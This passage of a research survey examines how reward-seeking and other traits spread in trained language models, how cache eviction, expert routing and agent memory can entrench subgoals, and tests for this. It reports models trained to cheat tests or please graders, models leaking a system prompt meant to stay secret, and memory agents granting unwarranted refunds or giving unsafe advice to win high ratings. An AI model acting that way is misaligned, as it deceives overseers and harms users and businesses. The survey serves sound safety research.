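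Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified each one correctly in a set of short programming tasks. They also measured versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

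*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but didn't find it. Olmo 3 and the original model differ in too many ways, including their training, to show why, but the result makes it risky to assume that training by reward automatically produces reward-seeking.

Even in o3, the experiments don't show a means turning into an end. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or might want it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Their measure counts both as reward-seeking. They also didn't show that the model first sought approval as a way to do its tasks well.

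A devaluation test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that the grader still scores its work but that nobody uses the scores any more. A model that wanted approval only to protect itself would then have no reason to seek it. If the model believed the documents and still broke promises to please the grader, it would seem much more likely that it wanted approval as an end.

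### How traits spread during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures the training pressures that raise or lower a trait. The aim is to identify which pressures encourage misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

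An exact equation for the spread of traits comes from separate work published a month earlier. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that one step of training obeys the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

Here *T* is the average level of a trait across the model's answers, and *s* is the amount in a particular answer. The weight *ω* is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term, in which E means an average, covers changes in an answer's trait score when the answer itself stays the same. It is zero for any trait that an observer can judge from the question and answer alone.

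Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants. These answers are correct 60% of the time and the others are correct 50% of the time, so 51% of all answers are correct. A training step raises this share to 53%, without favouring any correct answer over another. Correct answers have *ω* = 53/51 and wrong ones have *ω* = 47/49. The covariance between *ω* and whether an answer involves guessing is about 0.0007, so the share of answers that involve guessing rises from 10% to 10.07%.

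The gain is small, but training may repeat the step thousands of times. The trait spreads even though the grader never checks for it, and it only has to correlate with success, not cause it. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, and it works much like the parasite that earned credit in a classifier system.

They first tested the equation on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that the reward ignored. Training made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned reward, and rarer when the correlation was negative. The trait couldn't spread if no action had it to begin with.

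They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and changes in this influence closely followed the equation's estimate.

The equation also shows how training can leave a useless trait in place. Suppose guessing about the grader helps early on, but the model later gets every answer right with or without guessing. All the answers then earn the same reward, so the covariance is zero. GRPO stops changing the answers' probabilities, and the trait stays at the level it had reached. To remove it, training would need to penalize it or include tasks where it lowers the score.

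*Physics of RL*, an earlier post using a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough calculation suggests why. If a developer runs 10,000 training steps split evenly across 10 environments, a skill that is useful in only one of them gets 1,000 steps of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10 steps. A strategy that helps in every environment can benefit from all 10,000 steps in both cases.

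In the post's model, reward-seeking can be very unlikely at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is nearly straight on a graph with logarithmic scales, so the variety needed follows an approximate power law.

According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, skills such as arithmetic also work across many environments but aren't a form of reward-seeking. Doing what the user intended is another strategy that usually works everywhere. Training across varied environments therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it favours reward-seeking over doing what the user intended only where the grader rewards it more. That could happen often if graders have many flaws.

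More varied training may therefore reduce one kind of entrenchment and encourage another. Training in mazes with plenty of keys would make an agent less likely to collect spare ones. But an agent trained on thousands of different games might do best by working out how each one awards points.

This mathematics doesn't show that a means has become an end, because the equation describes how common a trait is, not why the model has it. If a model first tries to please the grader in order to do its task well, and later treats pleasing the grader as an end in itself, its answers may look the same to a judge who sees nothing else. Detecting the difference would require evidence about the model's internal computations, or a test in which the two motives lead to different actions.

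### Does accurate credit favour higher goals?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and that this doesn't necessarily make the agent want reward. If an agent never thinks about reward before getting it, training has no such thought to strengthen. The agent's own choices also determine what it experiences, and so what training can reinforce. On this view, an agent could easily end up with a collection of motives that each helped in some situation, including motives to pursue things that were only a means to an end.

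One objection is that this outcome depends on poor credit assignment. An agent's high-level strategies may produce tactics, which produce actions. Training will build up local habits if credit reaches only the thoughts closest to the action, but it should favor the strategies that earn the most reward if credit reaches the whole chain accurately.

Suppose an agent in the maze game has a plan to open the chests as quickly as possible, which earns 10 points per maze. It also has a habit of grabbing every key it sees, which earns 8. If credit always reaches the habit but reaches the plan only half the time, the plan gets an average of 5 points of credit and the habit gets 8. Training then favors the habit, even though the plan earns more points. If credit were accurate, training would favor the plan.

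Turner has denied assuming that credit assignment is this bad, and his point about thoughts that never occur also holds when credit assignment is perfect. Training can't strengthen a plan the agent never forms, just as it can't spread a trait that appears in no answer.

Backpropagation accurately traces how every weight in a language model affected each word, but credit assignment across words can be crude. GRPO, in its basic form, gives every word in an answer the same credit, so a pointless remark in a successful answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. With enough samples this error mostly averages out, because pointless remarks also appear in unsuccessful answers.

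*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes a more precise method. It trains a model to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, given other answers to the same question with their scores. Including these answers greatly improves the predictions, which can help identify the words that affected the result.

Better credit assignment should leave fewer habits that survive by accident, but it can't distinguish between goals that earn the same reward in training. When keys are scarce, even perfect credit assignment gives an agent little reason to prefer opening chests to collecting keys. Better credit assignment may also favour the wrong high-level goal. If the grader has flaws, exploiting them will sometimes earn more reward than doing the task, and an agent with accurate credit assignment will learn to exploit them sooner.

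*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes how, when a behaviour is highly rewarded in training, the model becomes more skilful at it and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of others the model might have acted on. Which motivation grows stronger therefore depends partly on which ones were already active.

The results from o3 leave the dispute unresolved. If pleasing the grader earned more reward than doing the task, the rise in reward-seeking is what we would expect under the objection. But the rise is also compatible with Turner's argument, because these models were already thinking about graders. In the reward-seeking evaluations by Højmark and colleagues, both the early and the late version openly thought about graders in about 30% of transcripts, so there were plenty of such thoughts for training to reinforce.

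## Memory and compute allocation inside transformers

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but the model still has to divide memory and computing time whenever it runs. Most language models are *transformers*, neural networks that process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Some transformers keep a token in memory because it has mattered so far, and some send most of their work to the parts of the network that did well early in training. Both policies resemble the suspected loop, although they favour a stored token or a block of weights rather than a subgoal.

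### Attention and the key-value cache

For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To process token *t*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, including *t* itself. The match between query *q* and key *k* determines an attention weight:

*a*(*t*, *i*) = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

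Attention in this sense is very different from the importance that atoms in OpenCog gain by being useful. The model computes new attention weights for every token, so a token with a large weight at one step may not have one at the next. A large weight also doesn't show that the token helped to achieve a goal.

Old keys and values don't change, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) estimate in *Expected Attention* that it takes up about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a million tokens of text. Some systems therefore delete entries as they go, called *eviction*, and need a rule for choosing which ones.

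### Keeping the heavy hitters

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, proposed keeping the tokens that have received the most attention in total, which they call heavy hitters. The cache has a fixed number of places, half for heavy hitters and half for the most recent tokens. At each step, the rule works like this:

1. The model computes the new token's attention to itself and to every entry in the cache.
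2. It adds each weight to that entry's running total.
3. If the cache is over its limit, it deletes the entry with the lowest total, leaving the most recent ones alone.

A deleted entry never comes back. Suppose the cache has four places, two of them for recent tokens, and the text is "Monday meeting cancelled, Friday instead, so". The table uses invented weights and treats each word as one token:

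| Word | Total after four words | Weight from "instead" | Weight from "so" | Final total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.65 | kept |
| meeting | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 | kept |
| cancelled | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 0.40 | deleted after "instead" |
| Friday | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.05 | deleted after "so" |
| instead | – | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | kept as recent |
| so | – | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | kept as recent |

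At the last step "Friday" gets 45% of the attention and "Monday" gets 5%, but the rule deletes "Friday" because its total is lower. One more step at the same weights would have put "Friday" ahead of "meeting". Some of the information from "Friday" may survive in the entries for "instead" and "so", which the model computed while "Friday" was still available.

This is a weaker feedback loop than Pólya's urn, because a high total only protects an entry from deletion and doesn't make it any more likely to receive attention at the next step. But a deleted entry can't receive any more attention, and the remaining entries share what it would have received.

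Older entries also have an unfair advantage because, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AhaKV*, an early token collects weights from more later tokens. They prove that expected totals fall with position under simple assumptions. If every token spread its attention evenly over a text of 3,600 tokens, the first token would total about 8.8 and the 1,500th about 0.9. In a real text of that length, Gu and colleagues found that H2O disproportionately deleted tokens after position 1,500. They suggest adding up only the most recent weights, so that every token's total includes the same number of weights.

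### When past attention is a poor guide

H2O often works well. Using H2O with a fifth of the full cache, the language model OPT-30B scored 84% on a test of cause and effect, compared with 85% with the full cache and 48% when it kept only recent tokens. *Moment-KV* (2026) describes a similar method that permanently deletes the entries with the lowest accumulated importance and keeps high-scoring entries however old they are.

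But the method relies on the same tokens staying important, and sometimes they don't. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, had a model summarize government reports and simulated deleting the less important half of its cache. The remaining half held 92% of the total importance on average, but only 34% at the worst moment. Averaging the scores from 32 recent tokens didn't help. Scoring each entry by its highest importance across those tokens, with a minimum score for all entries, raised the worst case to 61%. This gives one past peak more influence, so it could also protect an entry that is no longer useful, though only while the peak is within the last 32 tokens.

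Reasoning is harder because a model may need a fact from the question again much later. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *LazyEviction* that over 90% of tokens regained attention after a gap. When they halved the cache, H2O reduced one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.7% to 62.2%. Their own method scored 72.7%. It records the longest gap after which each entry has become important again, and favors keeping entries that haven't yet been idle that long.

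In these experiments, the harm from allocating memory by past use was usually that the model lost something it still needed, which isn't entrenchment.

### What eviction does to instructions

Eviction can make a model ignore one instruction while it follows another. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on two language models in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. They gave each model a *system prompt* (standing instructions from the developer), with one part on how to answer requests and another telling the model not to reveal its instructions. They compressed only the system prompt, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions.

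When the instruction to keep the prompt secret came first, the models still answered most requests correctly but started to reveal the prompt. Several compression methods had deleted much more of the secrecy instruction than of the other instruction. At very high compression, the models revealed less again because they had lost the text they were supposed to hide. Reversing the order of the instructions changed which one the models followed less well.

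The version of H2O in these tests divided the total attention each token received by the number of tokens that could have attended to it, and it favoured later instructions. Chen and colleagues think this is because tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, which lowers the average for early tokens. Small changes to a scoring rule can therefore reverse whether it favours early or late entries.

Chen and colleagues also tried *fair eviction*, which keeps the same fraction of each instruction. They measured the improvement by averaging the gain in accuracy and the fall in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40% to 70% of the prompt's entries deleted, one of the models, Llama3, improved by 0.22 under StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Under H2O it improved by 0.006, too little to distinguish from chance.

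Average results can hide such failures. *RAVEL-KV* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared compressed and full caches on 1,331 requests, using four compression methods and five cache sizes. In about 16% of the compressed runs, quality loss exceeded the paper's tolerance of 0.10.

In Chen and colleagues' secrecy experiment, the models lost an instruction that still applied, which is almost the reverse of entrenchment. But the same kind of deletion could entrench a subgoal. If the cache keeps an instruction but loses the reason for it, or loses a later message that the reason no longer applies, the model may keep following the instruction. The experiment doesn't test this, because its two instructions were independent of each other. CogPrime has a similar problem when it forgets why it adopted a subgoal.

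### Scoring by expected future use

A cache entry is worth keeping if later tokens will use it, but those tokens don't exist yet when the system has to choose. Devoto and colleagues estimate the later tokens' queries. They found that queries roughly follow a bell curve, so they can calculate the average attention each key should receive from future queries. They multiply this by the size of the entry's value, because a large weight on a tiny value has little effect. With half the cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 on a test of long texts, compared with 95.3 with the full cache. SnapKV, which ranks entries by recent attention, scored 55.7. But with 90% of the cache removed, Llama3.1-8B scored 30.6 with the new method and 43.4 with SnapKV.

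Kwon, Valko and Hougen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, have the model write several short continuations, then estimate how much its output would change without each cache entry. Their method takes 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as a competing method. *KVpop* (2026) describes training a model to predict which entries will receive attention. One model kept 94% of its full performance with 88% less cache.

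*Cache What Lasts* (2025) removes past use from the score. A small network gives each token a number *β* between 0 and 1 when the token first appears, and the token's influence after *n* further tokens is *β*ⁿ. After 100 tokens, 37% of the influence remains if *β* is 0.99, and 90% if *β* is 0.999. Later attention can't raise *β*, so the suspected loop can't start. The network might still set *β* too high for a token that soon becomes obsolete.

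Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, let importance spread between cache entries. One version of their method links entries that the same recent tokens attended to, much as OpenCog's Hebbian links join atoms that are important at the same time. An entry that contributes nothing itself could gain importance this way. But the method calculates the links from recent attention only, so the entry should lose that importance once its group falls out of use. With half the cache deleted, this version raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of long-text tasks from 45.4 to 46.6, so deleting entries can sometimes help.

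Some recent models avoid permanent deletion. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small *indexer* that rescores all earlier tokens for each new one, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. A token that the model has not attended to for 100,000 steps can be selected at the next one, because its earlier low scores don't count against it. *Twindex* (2026) explains that this saves computation, but the system still has to keep every past entry in memory.

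All these methods allocate places in memory or in the current calculation. Their scores measure how much the model uses an entry or probably will use it. This is local credit, since the score doesn't depend on whether the answer served the user's goal, and a model can use an entry heavily while writing a bad answer. An entry may hold part of an instruction that states a subgoal, but it is a record of text and doesn't pursue anything.

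### Experts that get most of the training

Many large models run only part of their network for each token. A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains many small networks, called *experts*, and a *router* that scores them and runs the highest-scoring few. Kimi K2, for example, has 384 experts and runs 8 for each token (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

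Training on a token improves only the experts that process it. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues noticed in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that the router tended to settle on the same few experts. These experts learned faster, so the router chose them even more. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model in which any early advantage can grow until the router sends everything to one expert.

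Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect of uneven load in a language model with 256 experts, four of which processed each token. Without any correction, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, so it processed about 28% of tokens instead of 1.6%. The model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 39.8 without a correction and about 35.6 with one. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so without the correction, the other 224 experts brought almost no benefit.

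The correction was a penalty, added to the error that training tries to reduce:

*L* = *w* × (standard deviation / mean)²

The standard deviation and mean are taken across the experts' *importance* values, and the designer sets *w*. An expert's importance is the total weight the router gives it over a batch of examples. If two experts have importances of 90 and 10, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 40 and the penalty is 0.64*w*. If both have 50, there is no penalty. Two experts with equal importance can still get different numbers of examples, because one might get a few with large weights and the other many with small ones. A second penalty therefore evens out the number of examples each expert gets. With *w* = 0.1 for both penalties, the busiest expert's load fell to 1.14 times the average.

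A penalty can interfere with learning if the best expert for a token is already busy. Many recent models therefore use a *bias*, a number added to each expert's score before the router chooses. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) gives the rule:

*b*ᵢ ← *b*ᵢ + *u* × sign(1/*E* − *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *E* is the number of experts and *ℓ*ᵢ is the share of the work that expert *i* received. The bias rises by *u* if the expert had less than its fair share and falls by *u* if it had more. It affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get.

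Suppose the router picks one of two experts, and always scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.5. At first, A gets all the work. If *u* is 0.001, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, so B catches up after 100 steps and begins to get some training. This is similar to penalizing a part for each turn it takes, which also gave the neglected part turns again when a leader was taking them all.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model that combines this bias with a small penalty for imbalance within each piece of text. Its developers found that routing could still become unstable late in training, and that gradually reducing *u* made it more stable. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) explains that balancing within a single text works against specialization because it sends closely related tokens to different experts. Li reports that Qwen3 instead balances across a whole training batch.

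Even so, some experts are used far more than others. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports "standing committees" of two to five experts that take up to 70.5% of the total routing weight, whatever the subject of the text. These experts may dominate because of early luck, or because they do something that nearly every token needs. Some designers include a shared expert that processes every token, so concentration alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

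The router allocates both computation and training. Unlike accumulated attention, its scores reflect a goal, because backpropagation adjusts them to reduce the model's prediction error. But an expert that never runs isn't trained, so the scores can't reflect how good it could become. By the time one expert dominates, it may be the best available, so using it is sensible even though a different training history would have produced a better model. This lock-in can leave the model much worse than it could have been, but the favoured expert is still useful. An expert also has no goal of its own, since it is a block of weights that may contribute to many behaviours.

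### A memory that stores surprises

A third kind of allocation is choosing what to write into a limited memory. *Titans* (2025) describes models that use attention for recent text and a small neural network for older text. This network's weights change while the model reads, so it can store associations without keeping a separate entry for each token.

For each token, the memory network tries to produce the token's value from its key. The gradient of its error, which shows how the weights should change to reduce that error, measures the model's *surprise*. The memory *M* then changes as follows:

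*S*ₜ = *ηS*ₜ₋₁ − *θ* × gradient

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The setting *θ* controls how strongly the current surprise affects the memory, and *η* controls how much earlier surprise carries over. A third setting, *α*, controls forgetting by shrinking everything in the memory by the same proportion. The model adjusts all three as it reads.

This is almost the opposite of H2O. If each repetition of a fact halves the memory's error, and we ignore forgetting and earlier surprise, only about 3% of the original error remains after five repetitions, so the next one adds very little. Under H2O, the hundredth use of an entry can add as much to its total as the first. If the fact changes, the memory's error becomes large again and the model overwrites the old version. This error resembles the brain's reward prediction errors, except that it concerns what the text contains, not how much reward it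 brings.

Surprise is also a poor measure of usefulness. A string of random characters is very surprising and usually worthless. An obsolete association can remain for a while if nothing in the text contradicts it, although using it doesn't strengthen it.

Surprise carried over from earlier tokens helps the model remember the tokens that follow a striking event, even if they are predictable. *ATLAS* (2025) develops the same approach but measures surprise over a stretch of text instead of one token at a time. It also points out that what the memory learns is typically lost when the memory is cleared, unlike written notes that an agent keeps outside the model.

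Researchers have had trouble checking the original Titans results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the first paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

These models allocate the capacity of their memory network. A stored association could describe a subgoal, but the model stores it because it was surprising, whether or not it was useful.

### How to test for an entrenched goal

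Expert routing is the clearest example of self-reinforcing allocation inside a transformer, and evicting cached tokens by accumulated attention is a weaker one. A memory like the one in Titans largely avoids the loop, because associations it has already learned well cause little further writing. To show that a subgoal is entrenched, researchers would need a devaluation test that also reveals whether the allocation rule sustains it.

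To test the effect of cache eviction, researchers could ask a model to write in short sentences because a user's screen reader is faulty. Many messages later, they would tell it that the screen reader works again and that the user prefers normal sentences. If the model changed its style when the cache kept every entry but not when it evicted some, then eviction would be causing the subgoal to persist. They could then repeat the eviction test while forcing the cache to keep the later message. If the model now changed its style, the earlier failure came from losing that message. If it didn't, they could also delete the old instruction's entries to see whether those were still affecting its style.

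A further test would put the subgoal of writing short sentences in conflict with the goal of helping the user read, by telling the model that short sentences now make the screen reader crash. If the model kept writing them with eviction but stopped without it, the subgoal would have displaced the goal under eviction.

To test whether expert routing entrenches a subgoal, researchers could look for experts that a model needs to pursue that subgoal but not for its other abilities. They could then train several copies of the model and give those experts an early advantage in half of them. If all the copies pursued the subgoal while it was useful, but only the copies with the early advantage continued after it became useless, the routing would be the likely cause of the persistence.

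## Language-model agents that reuse what worked before

A transformer's cache normally lasts for one conversation, so a habit that depends on it ends when the conversation does. Many agents built on language models also keep notes from one job to the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, saves records of past work and adds some of them to the model's input on later jobs. A scaffold that favours successful records runs the suspected loop in plain text:

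1. The model acts, for example by answering a customer.
2. The scaffold records what happened, either in full or as a short lesson.
3. It scores the record, often by how well the job went.
4. When a new job arrives, it retrieves a few records that look relevant and have good scores.
5. The model reads them and reuses what worked.
6. The scaffold scores the new result and updates the records behind it.

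The records don't pursue anything themselves, but they can entrench a subgoal by repeatedly leading the model back to it.

### How scaffolds score a memory

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Generative Agents, an influential early system that simulated 25 characters in a small town. It chose which memories to retrieve by adding three scores. Relevance measured how similar a memory was to the current situation, and importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned when the memory was created. Recency fell by 0.5% each game hour after the program last retrieved the memory.

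None of these scores depends on whether the memory helped. But retrieving a memory resets its recency score, so a memory that the program retrieves every day never loses more than about 11% of that score, while one it doesn't retrieve for a week loses 57%. As in OpenCog, using a memory makes the program more likely to use it again.

Later systems try to measure usefulness. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a playbook of short entries, each with a count of how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful. In *MemRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply reinforcement learning to the memories themselves. Their program filters out irrelevant memories, then picks the most useful of the rest, based on feedback from the environment.

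When an entry with a long record of helpful counts stops helping, it takes many failures to outweigh that record, as it would in CogPrime. A learned value can respond much faster. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, it falls from 100% to below 50% after 7 failures, however long the record. But the scaffold has to detect the failures first, which it often can't do.

### Where the reason for a refund gets lost

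Suppose an online shop wants its agent to treat customers fairly without wasting money. A batch of kettles turns out to be faulty, so the shop tells the agent to refund anyone who complains about one. Giving refunds is now a sensible subgoal.

| Step | What happens | What is left of the parent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent refunds a customer whose kettle leaks | The agent knows why the shop owes this refund |
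| Record | The scaffold saves "kettle complaint, gave full refund" | The reason is missing |
| Score | The customer gives five stars | The customer's opinion replaces the shop's goal |
| Retrieve | Another customer dislikes the colour of a sound kettle, and the record matches | The model sees an action and a rating |
| Reuse | The agent gives a full refund | The refund no longer serves the parent goal |
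| Rescore | The customer gives five stars | The record looks better than before |

The scaffold loses the parent goal when it saves the action without the reason for it, and again when it saves a rating that measures only the customer's satisfaction. If the record had included the leak, the model might have distinguished that case from one where the kettle was sound. But the five-star rating would still have counted in favour of refunds. The agent receives local credit, like Minsky's salesman Charles, whose record improved as long as his manager was pleased.

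Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw a real agent pick up a habit like this. They put a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B through 100 rounds with simulated users, and gave it 10 test requests after every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, the agent had agreed to an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

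So the habit didn't need a long record of success. It also isn't clearly a case of entrenchment, because the refund that started it earned credit without helping the business, like the parasite in a classifier system. The kettle refunds, by contrast, were useful at first.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with some past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well in the past over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without these past actions and feedback, none of the models gave an unsafe response.

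The memories therefore caused the failures. But the researchers wrote the cases to produce such failures, so 60% is not an estimate of how often they happen in ordinary use. The comparison also can't show whether the models would have copied the same actions without the ratings.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the underlying process as turning behaviour that worked under specific conditions into a general strategy. Minsky's tower builder makes this mistake when it concludes that pushing is always useful. *TAME* (2026) adds that if a scaffold repeatedly keeps whatever scores well, its memory may eventually consist mostly of high-scoring but untrustworthy strategies.

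### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is to instruct the models not to rely on their memories too heavily. Shao and colleagues used two sentences to tell the models to treat memories as references and make an independent decision. This had a large effect for such a short instruction, reducing unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, but about half the responses were still unsafe.

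Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested whether such remedies last as feedback builds up. They gave nine models a mixture of sound and misleading memories, then asked three rounds of related questions and stored each answer as a new memory. In some runs they also stored feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. These are the shares of GPT-5's answers that were unsafe, on 108 requests for advice:

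| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49% | 67% | 59% |
| Biased feedback | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Biased feedback, with safety instructions | 29% | 60% | 65% |
| Biased feedback, with tools to check and correct memories | 16% | 44% | 46% |

Comparing conditions within a round is safer than comparing rounds, because each round used different questions and some were harder. One of the other models, Qwen3-32B, gave more unsafe answers in later rounds even without memory. In round 3, biased feedback raised GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers from 59% to 78%.

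Letting the model correct its memories worked much better than warning it, but required extra steps to check and rewrite them. On 83 tool-use tasks, correction reduced GPT-5's unsafe actions in round 3 only from 87% to 74%. Those tasks are weaker evidence about memory, because Xie and colleagues also ran two Qwen models without memory, and they failed about as often as they did with it.

### Copying old work, including its mistakes

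One highly rated refund stored in memory could change an agent's later behaviour because models tend to copy the examples they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this *experience-following* in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

They studied three agents, mostly using the model GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned short driving routes, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with between 100 and 180 examples and worked through more than a thousand tasks. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under different rules for adding and deleting records:

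| What the scaffold keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, minus records it judges unhelpful | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

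Storing everything was worse than never adding a record. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same driving examples but replaced the agent's old routes with correct ones. The agent did better at once, and when the scaffold was storing everything, its advantage over the uncorrected agent kept growing. Mistakes in memory were producing new mistakes, which the scaffold then stored. *Hippo* (2026) similarly reports that an agent that accumulates experience without consolidating it can do worse than one with no memory.

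Deleting records by outcome is the most direct of these remedies for entrenchment. Once the scaffold has retrieved a record at least five times, it averages the results of the tasks that used the record and deletes the record if the average is too low. But the average covers the record's whole history, so with the hospital agent's threshold of 70%, the scaffold would keep a record with 100 successes through 42 failures in a row.

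The method also needs a reliable way to judge outputs. Xiong and colleagues got their good results by comparing every output with a known answer, to imitate a person checking each task. When a language model judged the outputs instead, deletion made two of the three agents worse. A shop that judged refund decisions by customer ratings would have the same problem, because it would delete records of staff politely refusing refunds.

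They also tried expiry, deleting any record that the scaffold had rarely or never retrieved during the last few hundred tasks. Expiry needs no judge. Combined with strict checking of new records, it shrank the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its accuracy. But a misleading record that matches many tasks keeps being retrieved, so it never expires. In the shop, the record of a kettle refund would stay as long as customers kept complaining about kettles.

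Expiry may be more useful when the work changes. Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks into three types and gave the agents one type after another. The agents usually performed about as well as they did when the tasks were mixed, and the hospital agent did better with both kinds of deletion combined than with deletion by outcome alone. However, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent drops an outdated subgoal, since records of the old tasks would seldom match the new ones.

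### Rules that come back after deletion

Deleting a bad rule from memory may not remove its effects. Suppose the shop's agent wrote itself the rule "refund all kettles" and has followed it 50 times. The shop finds the rule and deletes it, but the records of 50 highly rated refunds remain. The next time the scaffold searches its records for lessons, it may write the same rule again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. Their remedy is to keep records of what happened but no general rules. For each new task, the agent either reads some old records directly or writes guidance from them, and it discards the guidance afterwards. They compared this with storing the guidance, on simulated household chores and online shopping:

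| Model and task | Success when storing guidance | Success when discarding it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Although this agent writes its guidance afresh, it needed fewer model calls on average than agents with three other kinds of memory across nine combinations of model and task. It sometimes skipped the guidance and sometimes finished in fewer steps.

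The evidence that discarding guidance helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. Wang and colleagues found that bad rules were associated with earlier bad rules, which is consistent with the agent reproducing its errors but doesn't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones. Their agent would also still have the records of the 50 refunds, and could draw the wrong lesson from them every time.

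They also tested decay, but only in the part of the program that learns which kind of guidance works best. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent completed 96.0% of chores when each piece of feedback lost 0.2% of its weight for every newer one. It completed 88.7% with no decay, 87.3% with a decay of 1% and 90.0% with a decay of 2%. Feedback loses half its weight after about 350 newer entries at 0.2%, and after about 70 at 1%. The best rate probably depends on how quickly the work changes. Some of these differences may be luck, because each setting had only three runs and the results didn't consistently worsen as decay increased from 0.2%.

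### Keeping the reason with the memory

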